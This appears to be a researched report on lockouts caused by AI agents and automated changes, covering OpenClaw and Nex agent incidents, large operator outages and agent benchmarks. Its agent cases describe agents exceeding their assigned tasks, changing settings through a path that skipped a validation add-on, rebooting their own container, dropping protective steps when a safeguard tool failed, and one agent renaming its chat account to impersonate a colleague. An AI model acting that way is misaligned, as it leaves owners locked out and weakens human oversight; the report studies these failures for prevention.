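Another OpenClaw failure took place on 5 February 2026, according to the documentation of *Config Guard*, an add-on that checks configuration changes before OpenClaw applies them. The same text appears in more than one add-on directory. MuleRun lists it under the author name jzOcb, in a version dated 6 February, so the author seems to have written it within a day of the failure.

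An agent trying to switch to the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 entered the model name `claude-opus-4-6-20260205`, which did not exist. The name ends with the date of the failure, in the style of some earlier model names, which suggests that the agent guessed it. The gateway crashed repeatedly and fell back to the previous model until a person corrected the setting by hand. Because of the fallback, the service may have been interrupted several times rather than lost throughout.

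The author had already written the add-on, but on 5 February the agent changed the setting through OpenClaw's own `config.patch`, which did not call it. The add-on's checks therefore did not run, although according to the documentation they are guaranteed to run whether or not the agent cooperates.

*Config Guard* also warns that `config.patch` performs no validation, but this is probably too strong, because in the WhatsApp case the same command rejected an invalid setting twice. The two accounts may describe different versions. Or the command may check the form of a change but not its effect, in which case it would reject an unknown key but accept any text as a model name.

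The documentation lists five more failures from the previous day. In one, a configuration change deleted the Telegram settings, which would have cut off an owner who reached the agent only through Telegram. The list describes each failure in a single line and attributes one to a software update rather than an agent. Its author was promoting a tool to prevent such failures.

### A container that did not restart

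An agent called Nex ran in a container, an isolated environment on its owner's home server, and could change the container's configuration. *I Took Myself Offline. A Post-Mortem* (2026), published under the agent's name, describes an outage on 4 March 2026. While working on its own security settings, the agent changed a system-level configuration file and rebooted the container. The restart command returned an error and the container stayed down.

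According to a monitoring program's timeline in the post, the container went down at 09:04, came back briefly at 09:05, went down again at 09:07 and recovered at 09:12. That is six minutes offline, but the post gives the "actual downtime" as three minutes without explaining the difference. It also describes the work as tightening security but the change itself as relaxing restrictions.

The owner, Martin, started an older copy of the agent on his Mac, and it guided him through the recovery. A start command run directly on the host, the machine that runs the container, brought the container back with the new configuration still in place. According to the post, the setting was valid, but the normal restart procedure could not handle the change. If so, checking the configuration file beforehand would not have prevented the outage.

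A stopped container cannot start itself, so even a harmless change followed by a reboot depends on something outside the container to start it again. This agent had no access to the host once it was offline. The only precaution mentioned in the post is a plan to back up the agent's memory elsewhere, which was still on a to-do list.

### How reliable the accounts are

The Shlegeris case is the best documented, because a log of the session was available and both The Register and Slashdot's readers used it. But Shlegeris was watching before the reboot and chose not to intervene, so the outcome was partly his decision.

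For the server audit, readers can see only the commands and error messages the author chose to include. Some details are inconsistent. For example, he says the command typed into the console was 19 characters long, but the one he prints has 31. The central claim is better supported, since OpenBSD's manual independently confirms that `LoginGraceTime` does not belong in a `Match` block, and the FreeIPA tickets show that this type of error stops sshd. The author uses the story to promote a newsletter and a method of writing prompts, which gives him a reason to dramatize it.

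The posts about the OpenClaw gateway and the Nex container are both written as if by the agent involved. The error messages, deleted lines and monitoring times in them are still ordinary evidence, but their explanations of why the agent acted are weaker evidence. According to the gateway post, the agent suspected that the validation was too strict, but a language model asked to explain an earlier action can give a convincing reason that had no part in causing it. It is also unclear how much the owners edited either post.

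None of the five accounts includes how often an agent did similar work without trouble, so the failure rate can't be calculated from them. It could be 1% (five failures in 500 runs) or one in a million (five in five million).

### Features that recur

| Case | Where the agent ran | Last known step before the failure | What restored access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's desktop | On his laptop | Reboot | Not reported |
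| Server audit | Outside the server | Restart of sshd | Hosting company's console |
| WhatsApp message | Through the gateway | Restart of the gateway | Owner's own login to the computer |
| Wrong model name | Through the gateway | Change of model setting | Correction by hand |
| Nex | In the container | Reboot of the container | Command on the host |

In four of the five cases, the owner lost access at a restart or reboot. Before the restart, the old process was still running and the agent could have corrected its mistake. The restart ended that process and made the agent's access depend on untested settings. Because this pattern follows from how the systems work, the tendency to publish striking cases is unlikely to explain it. An agent that pauses to check before restarting a service it depends on does so at the last point where a repair is easy.

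Every agent also had permission to change something that its own access or operation depended on, and no technical control required a person to approve the final step. In the cases with a known recovery, someone used access that the change had not affected. Recovery also depended on where the agent ran. The audit agent ran outside the server, so it could help with the repair. Nex stopped along with its container, and the owner had to start an older copy on another computer.

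Shlegeris's agent and the audit agent clearly did more than their owners had asked, and keeping them within the scope of their tasks might have prevented those lockouts. But an agent can also cut off access while doing the job it was given. The OpenClaw agent that sent the WhatsApp message was pursuing its owner's request, and he had urged it to keep trying.

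## What operators' incident reports show about automated changes

Companies that run thousands of machines have also lost access to them after a single change, and several have published reports explaining how. Most of these cases involve automation that follows fixed rules to install updates, check commands or edit address records. The reports often include what changed, the minute it changed, and why the engineers could not simply change it back.

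### A security patch that removed routes

Datadog sells monitoring software and runs its service in five regions, on machines rented from three cloud companies. The regions have no direct network connections to each other, and Datadog normally changes one region at a time. Shortly after 06:00 UTC on 8 March 2023, machines in all five regions began to lose their network connections. *2023-03-08 Incident* (Lê-Quôc, 2023) reports that the company lost tens of thousands of machines within an hour.

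A security patch for systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, triggered the incident at Datadog. Datadog's machines ran Ubuntu with the default automatic update settings, which install patches between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC. Bernaille (2023) explains in *2023-03-08 incident* that installing the patch restarted systemd-networkd, the part of systemd that manages network settings. In the Ubuntu version that most of the machines used, each time this program starts, it deletes any routing rules it does not recognise.

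Linux decides where to send each packet by trying a list of routing rules in numerical order. Rule 0 normally makes the machine accept packets addressed to it. Cilium, the cluster networking software Datadog used, moves this rule to number 100 so that some of its own rules come first. When systemd-networkd restarted, it deleted the moved rule and Cilium's other rules, and nothing put rule 0 back. In Bernaille's example, only two of seven rules remained. The machine could still send packets, but it forwarded the replies back out to the network, where the cloud company discarded them. An SSH login needs traffic in both directions, so nobody could log in to restore the rules.

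Datadog had not found the fault in testing because it appears only when systemd-networkd restarts on a machine that is already in use. On a new or freshly rebooted machine, systemd-networkd starts before Cilium adds its rules, so there are none to delete. Ubuntu had issued no systemd security patch since Datadog began moving its production machines to the affected version in November 2022, so no such restart had happened before.

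Datadog's own rollout process would probably have limited the damage. Datadog starts on experimental clusters and waits between a week and a month before each further step. The automatic updater ran outside that process. Nobody had switched it off, although Datadog didn't depend on it because the company regularly replaces its machines with patched ones. The regions all followed the same default schedule even though they shared no network, so this is the shared-fault case from the earlier fleet calculation.

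On Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, the machines kept running without a network connection, and Datadog restarted them through the cloud companies' management interfaces. Amazon's cloud, AWS, classed the unreachable machines as unhealthy and replaced them automatically. By 08:00 it had replaced about 60% of those in Datadog's US1 region. Services that stored no data recovered quickly in the AWS region, so Datadog's engineers initially thought it was in better condition than the others. They later realised that replacing the machines had also destroyed the data on their local disks. The engineers had to rebuild that data from backups or by processing it again.

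### Why Datadog's recovery took a day

Restarting a machine is quick, but restoring all the machines in Datadog's European region took until 12:05 UTC. Bernaille explains why in a second post, on the recovery. The outage had disabled the company's monitoring and its access to the controls of Kubernetes, the software it uses to run its applications in containers across many machines, so the engineers needed time to discover that a restart would help.

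They then had to restart the machines in a strict order, because Datadog keeps the controls for most of its clusters inside other, "parent" clusters. The engineers restored the machines controlling the parent clusters by 08:45, the rest of the parent clusters by 09:30, and then the thousands of machines running applications. When they later tried to add machines to process the backlog of data, they reached Google Cloud's limit of 15,500 machines for the network and could not add more for almost four hours.

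In the AWS region, automated recovery slowed itself down. Each replacement machine needed a network interface from AWS. Cilium's controller requested one for every waiting machine and started again whenever a request failed. At the peak, each of the three largest clusters sent a request about every eight milliseconds, and AWS rejected more than 99% of such requests because they exceeded its rate limit. A bug had bypassed the controller's own limit. The clusters recovered at about 15:15, after the engineers paused automatic growth, deleted thousands of waiting machines and persuaded AWS to raise its limit.

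Datadog had all services working again at 08:58 on 9 March, almost 27 hours after the outage began. Between 450 and 750 people worked on the response. The company has since disabled the automatic updater and configured systemd-networkd to leave rules it did not create in place. Bernaille estimates that the update disconnected more than 60% of the company's machines, while a later Datadog post gives 50–60% of its production Kubernetes machines.

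### The same kind of fault at Heroku and OpenAI

On 10 June 2025, automatic updates disconnected machines at two more companies. Heroku hosts its customers' applications in containers called dynos. According to Heroku (2025), an operating-system update ran on production machines where it should have been disabled, and it restarted their networking services. An old script added the necessary routes only when a machine first started, so the routes were missing after the restart and the dynos on those machines could no longer make outbound connections.

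The disruption began at 06:00 UTC. Heroku's engineers found the missing routes at 11:54 and, at 13:42, traced them to the automatic update. The company's internal tools ran on the affected infrastructure, which slowed the response. Heroku lost tools and customers' connections, but it was probably not completely locked out, since its engineers could still compare healthy machines with unhealthy ones.

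Heroku could not stop the updates as soon as it knew the cause of the outage. A vendor had applied the update, and Heroku needed a vendor's help to cancel the token that authorised it. That took until 19:18, more than five and a half hours after the engineers identified the trigger. Until then, the updater could have disconnected more machines.

Heroku's status page ran on the same infrastructure, and Heroku later admitted that the page had appeared to show no active incidents. The company found a way to post updates on X at 13:58, almost eight hours after the disruption began. On a help page, it advised customers to stop each affected dyno with the command-line tool, which caused the platform to replace it. Heroku began replacing dynos across its whole fleet at 22:01 and declared the incident over at 05:50 the next morning.

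OpenAI's outage began 36 minutes after Heroku's. In its incident report, OpenAI said that a daily system update had restarted systemd-networkd on the rented GPU servers that run its models. The restart caused a conflict with other networking software and removed all routes from the affected servers. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed.

OpenAI's engineers re-imaged the machines, replacing the system on each one with a fresh copy. Full recovery took about 15 hours. The company attributes part of the delay to a lack of "break-glass" tools, which provide emergency access when the normal routes fail. Such tools might have let the engineers restore each machine's network without re-imaging the machine.

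The Heroku and OpenAI outages both began in the hour when Ubuntu installs updates by default. A single Ubuntu patch would explain this, but neither company identifies one. The software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer attributes Heroku's outage to an automatic Ubuntu update and criticises the company for giving so few specifics. The missing details make Heroku's report less useful to other operators. Bernaille's account lists the program, the versions and the setting that prevents the fault, so other operators could use it to check their own machines. He had published that information two years before these outages, but a company that fixes its own machines does not change other companies' defaults.

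### A security update that stopped Windows from starting

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, it includes a driver that runs in the core of the operating system and loads early in startup to detect malware that also starts early. CrowdStrike regularly updates the sensor with configuration files that describe new attack techniques. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released one that made Windows crash. More than 8 million machines began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

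The fault occurred because the definition for this type of file listed 21 input values but the sensor supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never needed to read it. The new file contained a specific pattern for that position. When the sensor tried to compare the pattern with the missing value, it read invalid memory and crashed the whole system.

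CrowdStrike's validation program had passed the file because it compared the file with the definition, which had 21 values, and not with the sensor, which had 20. A stress test in March had also missed the mismatch, because its test file also accepted anything in the 21st position. The `sshd -t` command has a similar limitation.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but most of the repair work remained. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the sensor saves these files to disk, so the faulty one was still there after each restart. A machine that keeps crashing early in startup can't accept a remote login, and it may not stay up long enough to download a corrected file. Someone then has to reach its disk another way, which for an office computer usually means going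 to it in person. The failure of Shlegeris's desktop was similar but affected only one machine.

The recovery figures are consistent with slow repair by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that customers and engineers brought many machines back within hours. But in CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows sensors online did not pass 97% of its earlier level until 24 July and reached about 99% on 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days. The percentages include sensors that never received the file, so the share of affected machines back online on 24 July was probably lower than 97%.

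Customers could choose to run an older version of the sensor program, and CrowdStrike released new versions in stages. Neither precaution covered the configuration files. CrowdStrike emphasises that these files contain data, not program code, and it released them through a lighter process. It has since started releasing them in stages too, and it lets customers decide when and where to install them.

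### Recovery access that failed with the backbone

Datadog could restart many of its machines because the cloud companies' management systems could still control them. Facebook, now Meta, owned the network that failed on 4 October 2021. Its backbone connects its data centres around the world. During routine maintenance, a command intended to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected all of it (Facebook, 2021). Facebook did not specify in its report the next day whether a person or a program issued the command. The company had an audit tool to block such mistakes, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one.

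Another piece of automation then spread the failure. Facebook's DNS servers translate the names of its websites into numerical addresses. They announce their own addresses to the rest of the internet through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share which addresses they can reach. A DNS server that cannot contact the data centres withdraws its announcement, on the assumption that its own connection is faulty. This works when one site fails, because the servers at other sites can still answer. But on 4 October every site lost contact with the data centres, so all the servers withdrew their announcements and became unreachable from the internet, even though they were still running.

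Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the network, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they normally used to investigate outages. The out-of-band network was down too, so the company had to send engineers to the data centres. Strict security delayed their entry, and the routers were designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers then restored services gradually, because electricity use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden rise could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes.

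Facebook argued that better day-to-day security was worth this slow recovery. That is plausible if such failures are rare, but we can't tell from a single incident how rare they are. An operator could also keep strict physical security and have an out-of-band network that survives a backbone failure.

Facebook did not say how long the outage lasted or why the out-of-band network failed, though both details would help others. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, measuring from outside, found that the outage lasted more than seven hours. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the audit tool, a Facebook spokesman replied that the company had nothing to add to its post.

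### A management network that depended on the failed core

A person, not a program, caused the outage at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, but the way Rogers lost its management access would be equally possible after an automated change. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecommunications regulator, is an independent account of the outage that draws on the company's documents and interviews with its staff.

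At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time on 8 July 2022, Rogers employees deleted a filter from the distribution routers while tidying up their configuration. These routers connect customers' networks to the core routers, which carry all of the company's traffic. The filter had limited which routes the distribution routers passed on. Without it, they sent full internet routing tables to the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing capacity and began failing within two minutes. Rogers could have limited the number of routes the core routers would accept, but had not.

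More than 12 million customers lost service, and many of them could not call the emergency number 911. Rogers used the same core network for mobile phones, home internet and business connections, so all three failed together.

Rogers engineers normally reached the routers through a management network, but that network also ran through the core. The network operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Employees relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet access, so they had trouble contacting each other. They took just over two hours to reach the operations centre, and the company took almost five hours to send SIM cards from competing mobile networks to its remote sites. Engineers had to travel to the routers. They had no error logs at first and needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

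The number of changes made that night also delayed the diagnosis. Rogers had scheduled several, and its incident team suspected two of them. Technicians concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the faulty setting was on the distribution routers.

Rogers had not configured automatic rollback on either type of router. Xona Partners recommend such tools but say it is unclear whether rollback on the distribution routers would have helped. The outage lasted about 26 hours, until 7:00 a.m. on 9 July.

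Rogers has since built a separate management network and limited the routing data that its core routers accept. The regulator, the CRTC, accepted in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that these and other measures had addressed the cause. The outside review faults Rogers for several omissions, and such a review is more credible than a company's own account when it assigns blame. But the review's public version has many redactions, including much of the detail about how the engineers regained access.

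### Automation that could not repair its own error

In October 2025 AWS had an outage in which its automation caused a fault and prevented its own later updates from correcting it. The fault was in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. In each region, DynamoDB uses hundreds of thousands of DNS records to direct requests to working servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two programs that maintain these records. The DNS Planner regularly produces a plan listing the servers to use, and three independent copies of the DNS Enactor apply the plans.

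Late on 19 October, in the Northern Virginia region, the programs interacted as follows:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, but then met unusual delays while applying it.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and another Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It did not repeat its earlier check, which was now out of date.
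4. The other Enactor began its routine deletion of old plans and deleted the plan that had just come into force.

The deletion removed every address from the record, so no program could look up the service. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying a new plan. Each program had done what its designers intended, and AWS had run three copies of the Enactor for reliability. Two language-model agents changing the same server's firewall could interfere with each other in the same way.

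Engineers had to correct the DNS record by hand. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and they identified the DNS fault at 12:38 a.m., but some of their own tools depended on DynamoDB. They had repaired key tools with temporary fixes by 1:15 a.m. and restored the record by 2:25 a.m.

The disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. because other automation had fallen behind. AWS manages its physical servers through leases, which its software has to renew regularly. So many leases had expired that new ones ran out before the software could finish the work, and it kept queuing more attempts. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers reduced the number of incoming requests and restarted parts of the system. Later, an automatic health check began removing working equipment from service because network settings had not yet reached some new machines, and the engineers had to switch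 off part of that automation too.

Rented machines that were already running stayed up, but some customers had trouble managing them. For about an hour and a half, many customers could not sign in to the AWS console, and nobody could open a support case until 2:40 a.m. A customer who had locked themselves out of a server that night might have found the recovery console unavailable too. Heroku, which runs on AWS, lost some of its monitoring and its ability to set up new machines. According to Heroku's *Incident Review* (2025), keeping its control software in a single region had made this worse.

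### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft, several large US banks and the US National Security Agency had outages in November 2026. The available accounts do not mention any loss of management access, so none of the outages is a confirmed lockout.

Microsoft's outage began on 12 November, lasted about 24 hours, and affected the email service Exchange Online and other services that depend on it. According to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, Microsoft attributed the outage to a latent software problem that surfaced amid changes in network traffic and reduced gateway capacity. The company said neither a cyberattack nor an AI agent was responsible.

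Microsoft's engineers struggled to diagnose the outage, according to internal memos obtained by Reuters and summarised in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026). They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats because the data they needed was spread across several internal systems. The difficulty described is in finding the fault, not in reaching the machines. Microsoft now aims to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by using more AI agents for diagnosis.

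The outage also shut some people out of systems that Microsoft did not run. Lawyers in Brazil need a code sent by email to file court documents online, and many could not reliably receive it. The country's National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines for two days. An operator who receives login codes by email could lose access to a working server in the same way.

AI may have had an indirect role in the outages at the banks and the NSA. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that organisations had installed security patches badly. AI tools had found many of the flaws that technical teams were rushing to fix. This explanation comes from a politician's office and industry executives, and it lacks the technical detail of an operator's report. If it is correct, more patches create more opportunities for failures like Datadog's,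 even when no AI agent installs them.

### Comparing the recovery paths

The recovery times below are only roughly comparable, because each operator decides when an incident is over.

| Incident | Who or what made the change | What it altered | Recovery path that survived | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog, March 2023 | Ubuntu's automatic updater | Routing rules on each machine | Cloud companies' restart and replacement functions | 27 hours |
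| Heroku, June 2025 | Automatic system update from a vendor | Network routes on each machine | Replacement of dynos | 24 hours |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Daily system update | Network routes on each machine | Re-imaging of machines | 15 hours |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | CrowdStrike, through its update system | A file read by a Windows driver | Direct access to each machine's disk | 10 days for about 99% of sensors |
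| Facebook, October 2021 | Maintenance command that an audit tool failed to block | Connections between data centres | Engineers on site | More than 7 hours |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Employees | A filter on routers | Engineers on site | 26 hours |
| AWS, October 2025 | DNS automation | The address record of a database service | Manual correction by engineers | 2.6 hours for the record, 14.5 in total |

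Restarting helped some machines but not others, depending on where the fault was. Datadog's machines recovered after a restart because the updater had changed only their running settings. CrowdStrike's customers had machines with a faulty file on disk, which they loaded again at each restart.

Renting virtual machines made remote recovery easier, because the cloud company controls each machine from outside and can restart or replace it even when its network isn't working. Facebook and Rogers ran their own networks, and when their management access failed along with those networks, someone had to travel to the equipment. On AWS, replacing machines restored capacity quickly but destroyed data that a restart would have kept. An automated system that replaces every unreachable machine can cause the same kind of data loss.

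In several cases, engineers had to stop some automation before their repairs would last. Heroku got its vendor to cancel the update token, OpenAI halted its background updates, and Datadog paused the software that kept adding machines. AWS disabled its DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. The owner of the OpenClaw gateway had to do the same on one computer. An operator therefore needs to be able to switch an agent off even after it has damaged the network.

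### Earlier successes as evidence of safety

Operators rarely publish analyses of uneventful updates, so their incident reports can't show how often automated changes go well. The reports do record some of the successes that came before each failure, and these successes made at least two of the operators less cautious.

Rogers carried out its network upgrade in seven phases, and the sixth caused the outage. Rogers initially rated the work as high risk, but its rating software took earlier successes into account and had lowered the rating to "Low" by the sixth phase. Low-risk changes needed no laboratory test or approval from senior staff. Five successes are weak evidence of low risk, even if the phases are independent and equally risky. With a 45% chance of failure in each phase, all five would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The phases also involved different changes,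 so success in one was little evidence that the next would succeed.

CrowdStrike and Datadog both relied on earlier changes that had gone well but had never tested the part that later failed. CrowdStrike cites four trouble-free releases of the same type of file among its reasons for trusting the faulty one. None of the four had used the 21st value, so they could not have revealed the mismatch. Datadog had left Ubuntu's automatic updates on because they had caused no problems for years, but in that time systemd-networkd had not restarted on the new version.

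To calculate a failure rate, an operator would have to count all its changes and sort them by type. Large operators probably have the logs to do this. Datadog, for example, uses its standard change process dozens of times a day. But the March 2023 patch that disconnected the machines bypassed that process, so a complete count of the changes made through it would have left out the patch.

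## What controlled tests and incident counts measure

A brief search of the research literature found no experiment that measures how often language-model agents lock themselves out of machines, though one may exist. The closest published tests measure other things, such as whether agents configure a network correctly or recover after a step fails.

A test can record a lockout only if the agent works over a connection that its own changes can break. The test must also include a new login attempt from outside, because the agent's open session may survive the mistake. The machine then has to stay locked long enough to show what recovery takes. Many tests start every run from a fresh copy of the system, which makes the runs comparable but hides the work needed to recover from a lockout, since the next run begins with a working machine.

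### Tests of agents that manage networks and cloud services

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 480 tasks on emulated routers, which run a manufacturer's router software without the physical device. The tasks came from 96 templates, each with five variants that differed in details such as addresses. Four models attempted every task both with and without "thinking" (extra reasoning before each action), making 3,840 runs. An agent had 20 turns, in which it could read the settings, change them, run diagnostic commands or wait. Hidden tests then checked whether the network did what the task required.

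With thinking turned off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 85.2% of its tasks, the best result, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B passed 4.6%, the worst. The better agents spent more of their turns checking the network, and the DeepSeek models used 52–59% of their actions for this.

In 23.5% of its runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used all 20 turns without declaring the task finished. The published rates imply that in about half of those runs, the agent kept checking or changing a network that was already correct. On a live network, each unnecessary change could cause a lockout.

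The remaining 14.8% of tasks can't be read as a lockout rate, because the benchmark's own interface connects the agent to the routers and the hidden tests check the behaviour named in the task, not whether an operator can still log in. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration can pass every test and still break connections outside the task, because they test for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them. An agent could therefore pass even if it closed the management port.

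The checks in *NetArena* (2025) have a similar gap. One of its tests introduces network faults into an application running on Kubernetes, and an agent tries to repair them. Helper containers, which stay inside the cluster for the whole benchmark, test whether the parts of the application can reach each other. They would not detect that an administrator outside the cluster had lost access.

*NetAgentBench* (2026) represents a network task as a finite state machine, which is a list of possible states and the moves between them. This could suit a lockout test well, because a lockout would be a state the agent could not get back from by its own actions.

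*STRATUS* uses several language-model agents to detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services, including one agent that undoes changes. The system works through Kubernetes controls, so it can undo changes only when those controls are reachable, and they were unreachable in Datadog's outage.

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports that the benchmark accidentally lost its own control server. Many tests ran in parallel, and one central server provided the agents' tools and passed commands and results back and forth. Something a model did triggered a bug in the researchers' server code, and the server was deleted. All the parallel runs failed, and the researchers had to reinstall the server. They planned to give each run its own server in the next version. The incident shows that an agent can disable the equipment that is testing it, though the paper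 doesn't give a rate for this failure.

### Tests of recovery after a failed step

If an agent enables a firewall and the connection drops before the reply arrives, the agent cannot tell whether the command ran. *UndoBench* (2026) tests this kind of uncertainty with pairs of runs of the same task, one normal and one with a fault, such as a lost acknowledgement after a change has taken effect. The main test had 12 tasks and 2,880 pairs.

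Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs but recovered in only 39.0% of the runs with a fault. Some of those failures occurred because the agent could not do the task even without a fault. Among pairs where the normal run succeeded, agents recovered in 46.7%. The rate depends heavily on the tasks, and was 60.2% on a separate set of ten.

In a small side experiment, a script queried the remote system to check whether the change had taken effect before trying again. This avoided a redundant retry in all 40 simulated cases. The experiment covered two tasks and no language model made the decisions, so it illustrates the method but does not estimate how well agents would use it. The method also needs a working connection, which a locked-out agent does not have.

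Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs to find where long runs go wrong. The runs came from six systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions and programming. The first error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the final failure, but in 60 of these no agent acted on it. Agents or tools responded in 34 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. The responses often changed the next action without correcting the false belief behind it.

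Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have made the same error again. For example, an agent that sets firewall rules on the assumption that SSH always uses port 22 would repeat its mistake after a rollback unless it learned why the first attempt had failed.

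Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have both detected and reached each error. An independent reviewer could have done so in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task's scope in 67%, and checkpoints in only one run. The checkpoint figure is far below 35, probably because checkpoints can restore an earlier state but cannot detect errors.

These findings are less certain than the precise numbers make them look, because Claude classified the runs and no person independently checked a sample. Claude's choice of first error was within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the comparable runs, although the people who wrote those labels were answering a slightly different question. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so none could have produced a lockout.

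Wang and colleagues separately describe a run that is closer to a lockout. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state would have left the account renamed.

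The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that researchers treat rollback as a mechanism and "almost never as a *measured capability*". Database engineers already measure how long recovery takes and how much recent work it loses, but agent researchers have not adopted these measures or agreed on when an agent counts as recovered. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) reports that nobody has studied coordinated rollback when one agent changes several kinds of system, such as files, a database and a web service. It proposes labelling every change with the task that caused it, so that software can find and reverse all the changes from one task.

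Recovery also depends on where recovery information is kept. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) reports a fault test in which one system kept its tools, sessions and recovery records in a single running program. The fault destroyed every affected session because the records were in the same failure domain as the work they protected.

### Tests of safeguards during recovery

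A safeguard helps only if the agent keeps using it when something goes wrong. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do, using tasks that required a protective step before a risky one, such as copying a file before changing it. Seven models attempted 12 kinds of task in 756 runs. The researchers made the protective tool fail temporarily in a third of the runs, introduced faults at random in another third, and added no faults to the rest.

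When the protective tool failed, agents went ahead without protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), compared with 9 of 247 when the faults were random. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed its task, so a test of the result alone would have counted them as successes. An agent that is supposed to schedule a rollback before changing a firewall might likewise make the change even though the scheduling had failed.

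Agents also skipped the protective step in 84 of 251 runs (33.5%) when nothing had failed. The models differed widely in runs with a targeted failure. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs, while GPT-4.1 mini left it out from the start in 25 of 36.

In a second experiment, agents continued without protection in 68 of 1,296 runs even after a verification tool had correctly reported that it was missing. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the tool could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

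Ma and colleagues then tested a defence called ARGUS, which blocks a risky action until the protection is in place. In 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred in the group without ARGUS. A working block should achieve this, so the number of tasks the agents could still finish is more informative. When the protective tool had failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone. It finished 21 of 33 when ARGUS also explained what was missing and how to proceed. The tools were local and each run used an isolated copy of the files, so the agents had no remote login to lose.

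*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines rollback with a gradual loss of privileges. The system regularly saves a checkpoint. If it detects an attack on the agent, such as hidden instructions in a document, it returns to the last checkpoint and withdraws the most dangerous class of tools. After further alarms, it removes network tools, then the ability to run programs, and finally the ability to write files. The agent regains one level of privileges after a series of safe actions, for example five.

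The tests ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in two modes on 200 tasks, each without an attack and under five types of attack. With a simple agent in the non-thinking mode, the share of unsafe runs fell from 51.2% to 28.7%, while the share of tasks that received a meaningful response barely changed, from 95.3% to 94.3%. When a second agent acted as critic, the share of tasks that received a meaningful response fell more, from 86.5% to 77.9%. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much rollback contributed.

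The test used simulated tools, and Lin and colleagues trigger rollback when they detect an attack, not when they lose contact with a machine. Withdrawing an agent's privileges could even cause a lockout. If an agent turns on a firewall and loses its network tools before it allows SSH, it can no longer correct the rules.

Of these researchers, only Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, name accidental account lockouts as a failure their design should prevent. Their system investigates possible intruders on a company network and recommends responses, such as isolating a computer. Every recommendation must include a script that reverses it, and the design calls for trying each response on a simulated copy of the network first, partly to avoid cutting off a login server.

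The published tests do not cover either safeguard. The system's trained decision program can only gather information, in one of four ways, or give a final verdict, and none of these actions can lock anyone out. On eight days of recorded network events, 91% of its alarms were correct and it found 87% of the labelled intrusions. Nobody isolated any computers during the test, but isolating one after every alarm would have been a mistake about 9% of the time.

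Vallabhaneni and colleagues also describe the approval rule inconsistently. They say in one place that a person must approve every infrastructure change, and in another that the system may make reversible changes after an automatic check. They report a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that includes human approval, but the stages they list add up to 6.33 seconds without any time for a person to decide.

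### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Counts of real incidents avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but only part of what happens becomes public. The number of published lockouts is roughly

published lockouts = changes made × lockout rate × share of lockouts published.

A reader can count only the number on the left, so the rate remains unknown.

Without the number of changes, it is also hard to compare agents with people. Suppose that people's changes caused 80 lockouts in a year and agents' changes caused 20. If agents made only 5% of the changes, their rate per change was almost five times as high as people's, even though their lower count makes them look safer.

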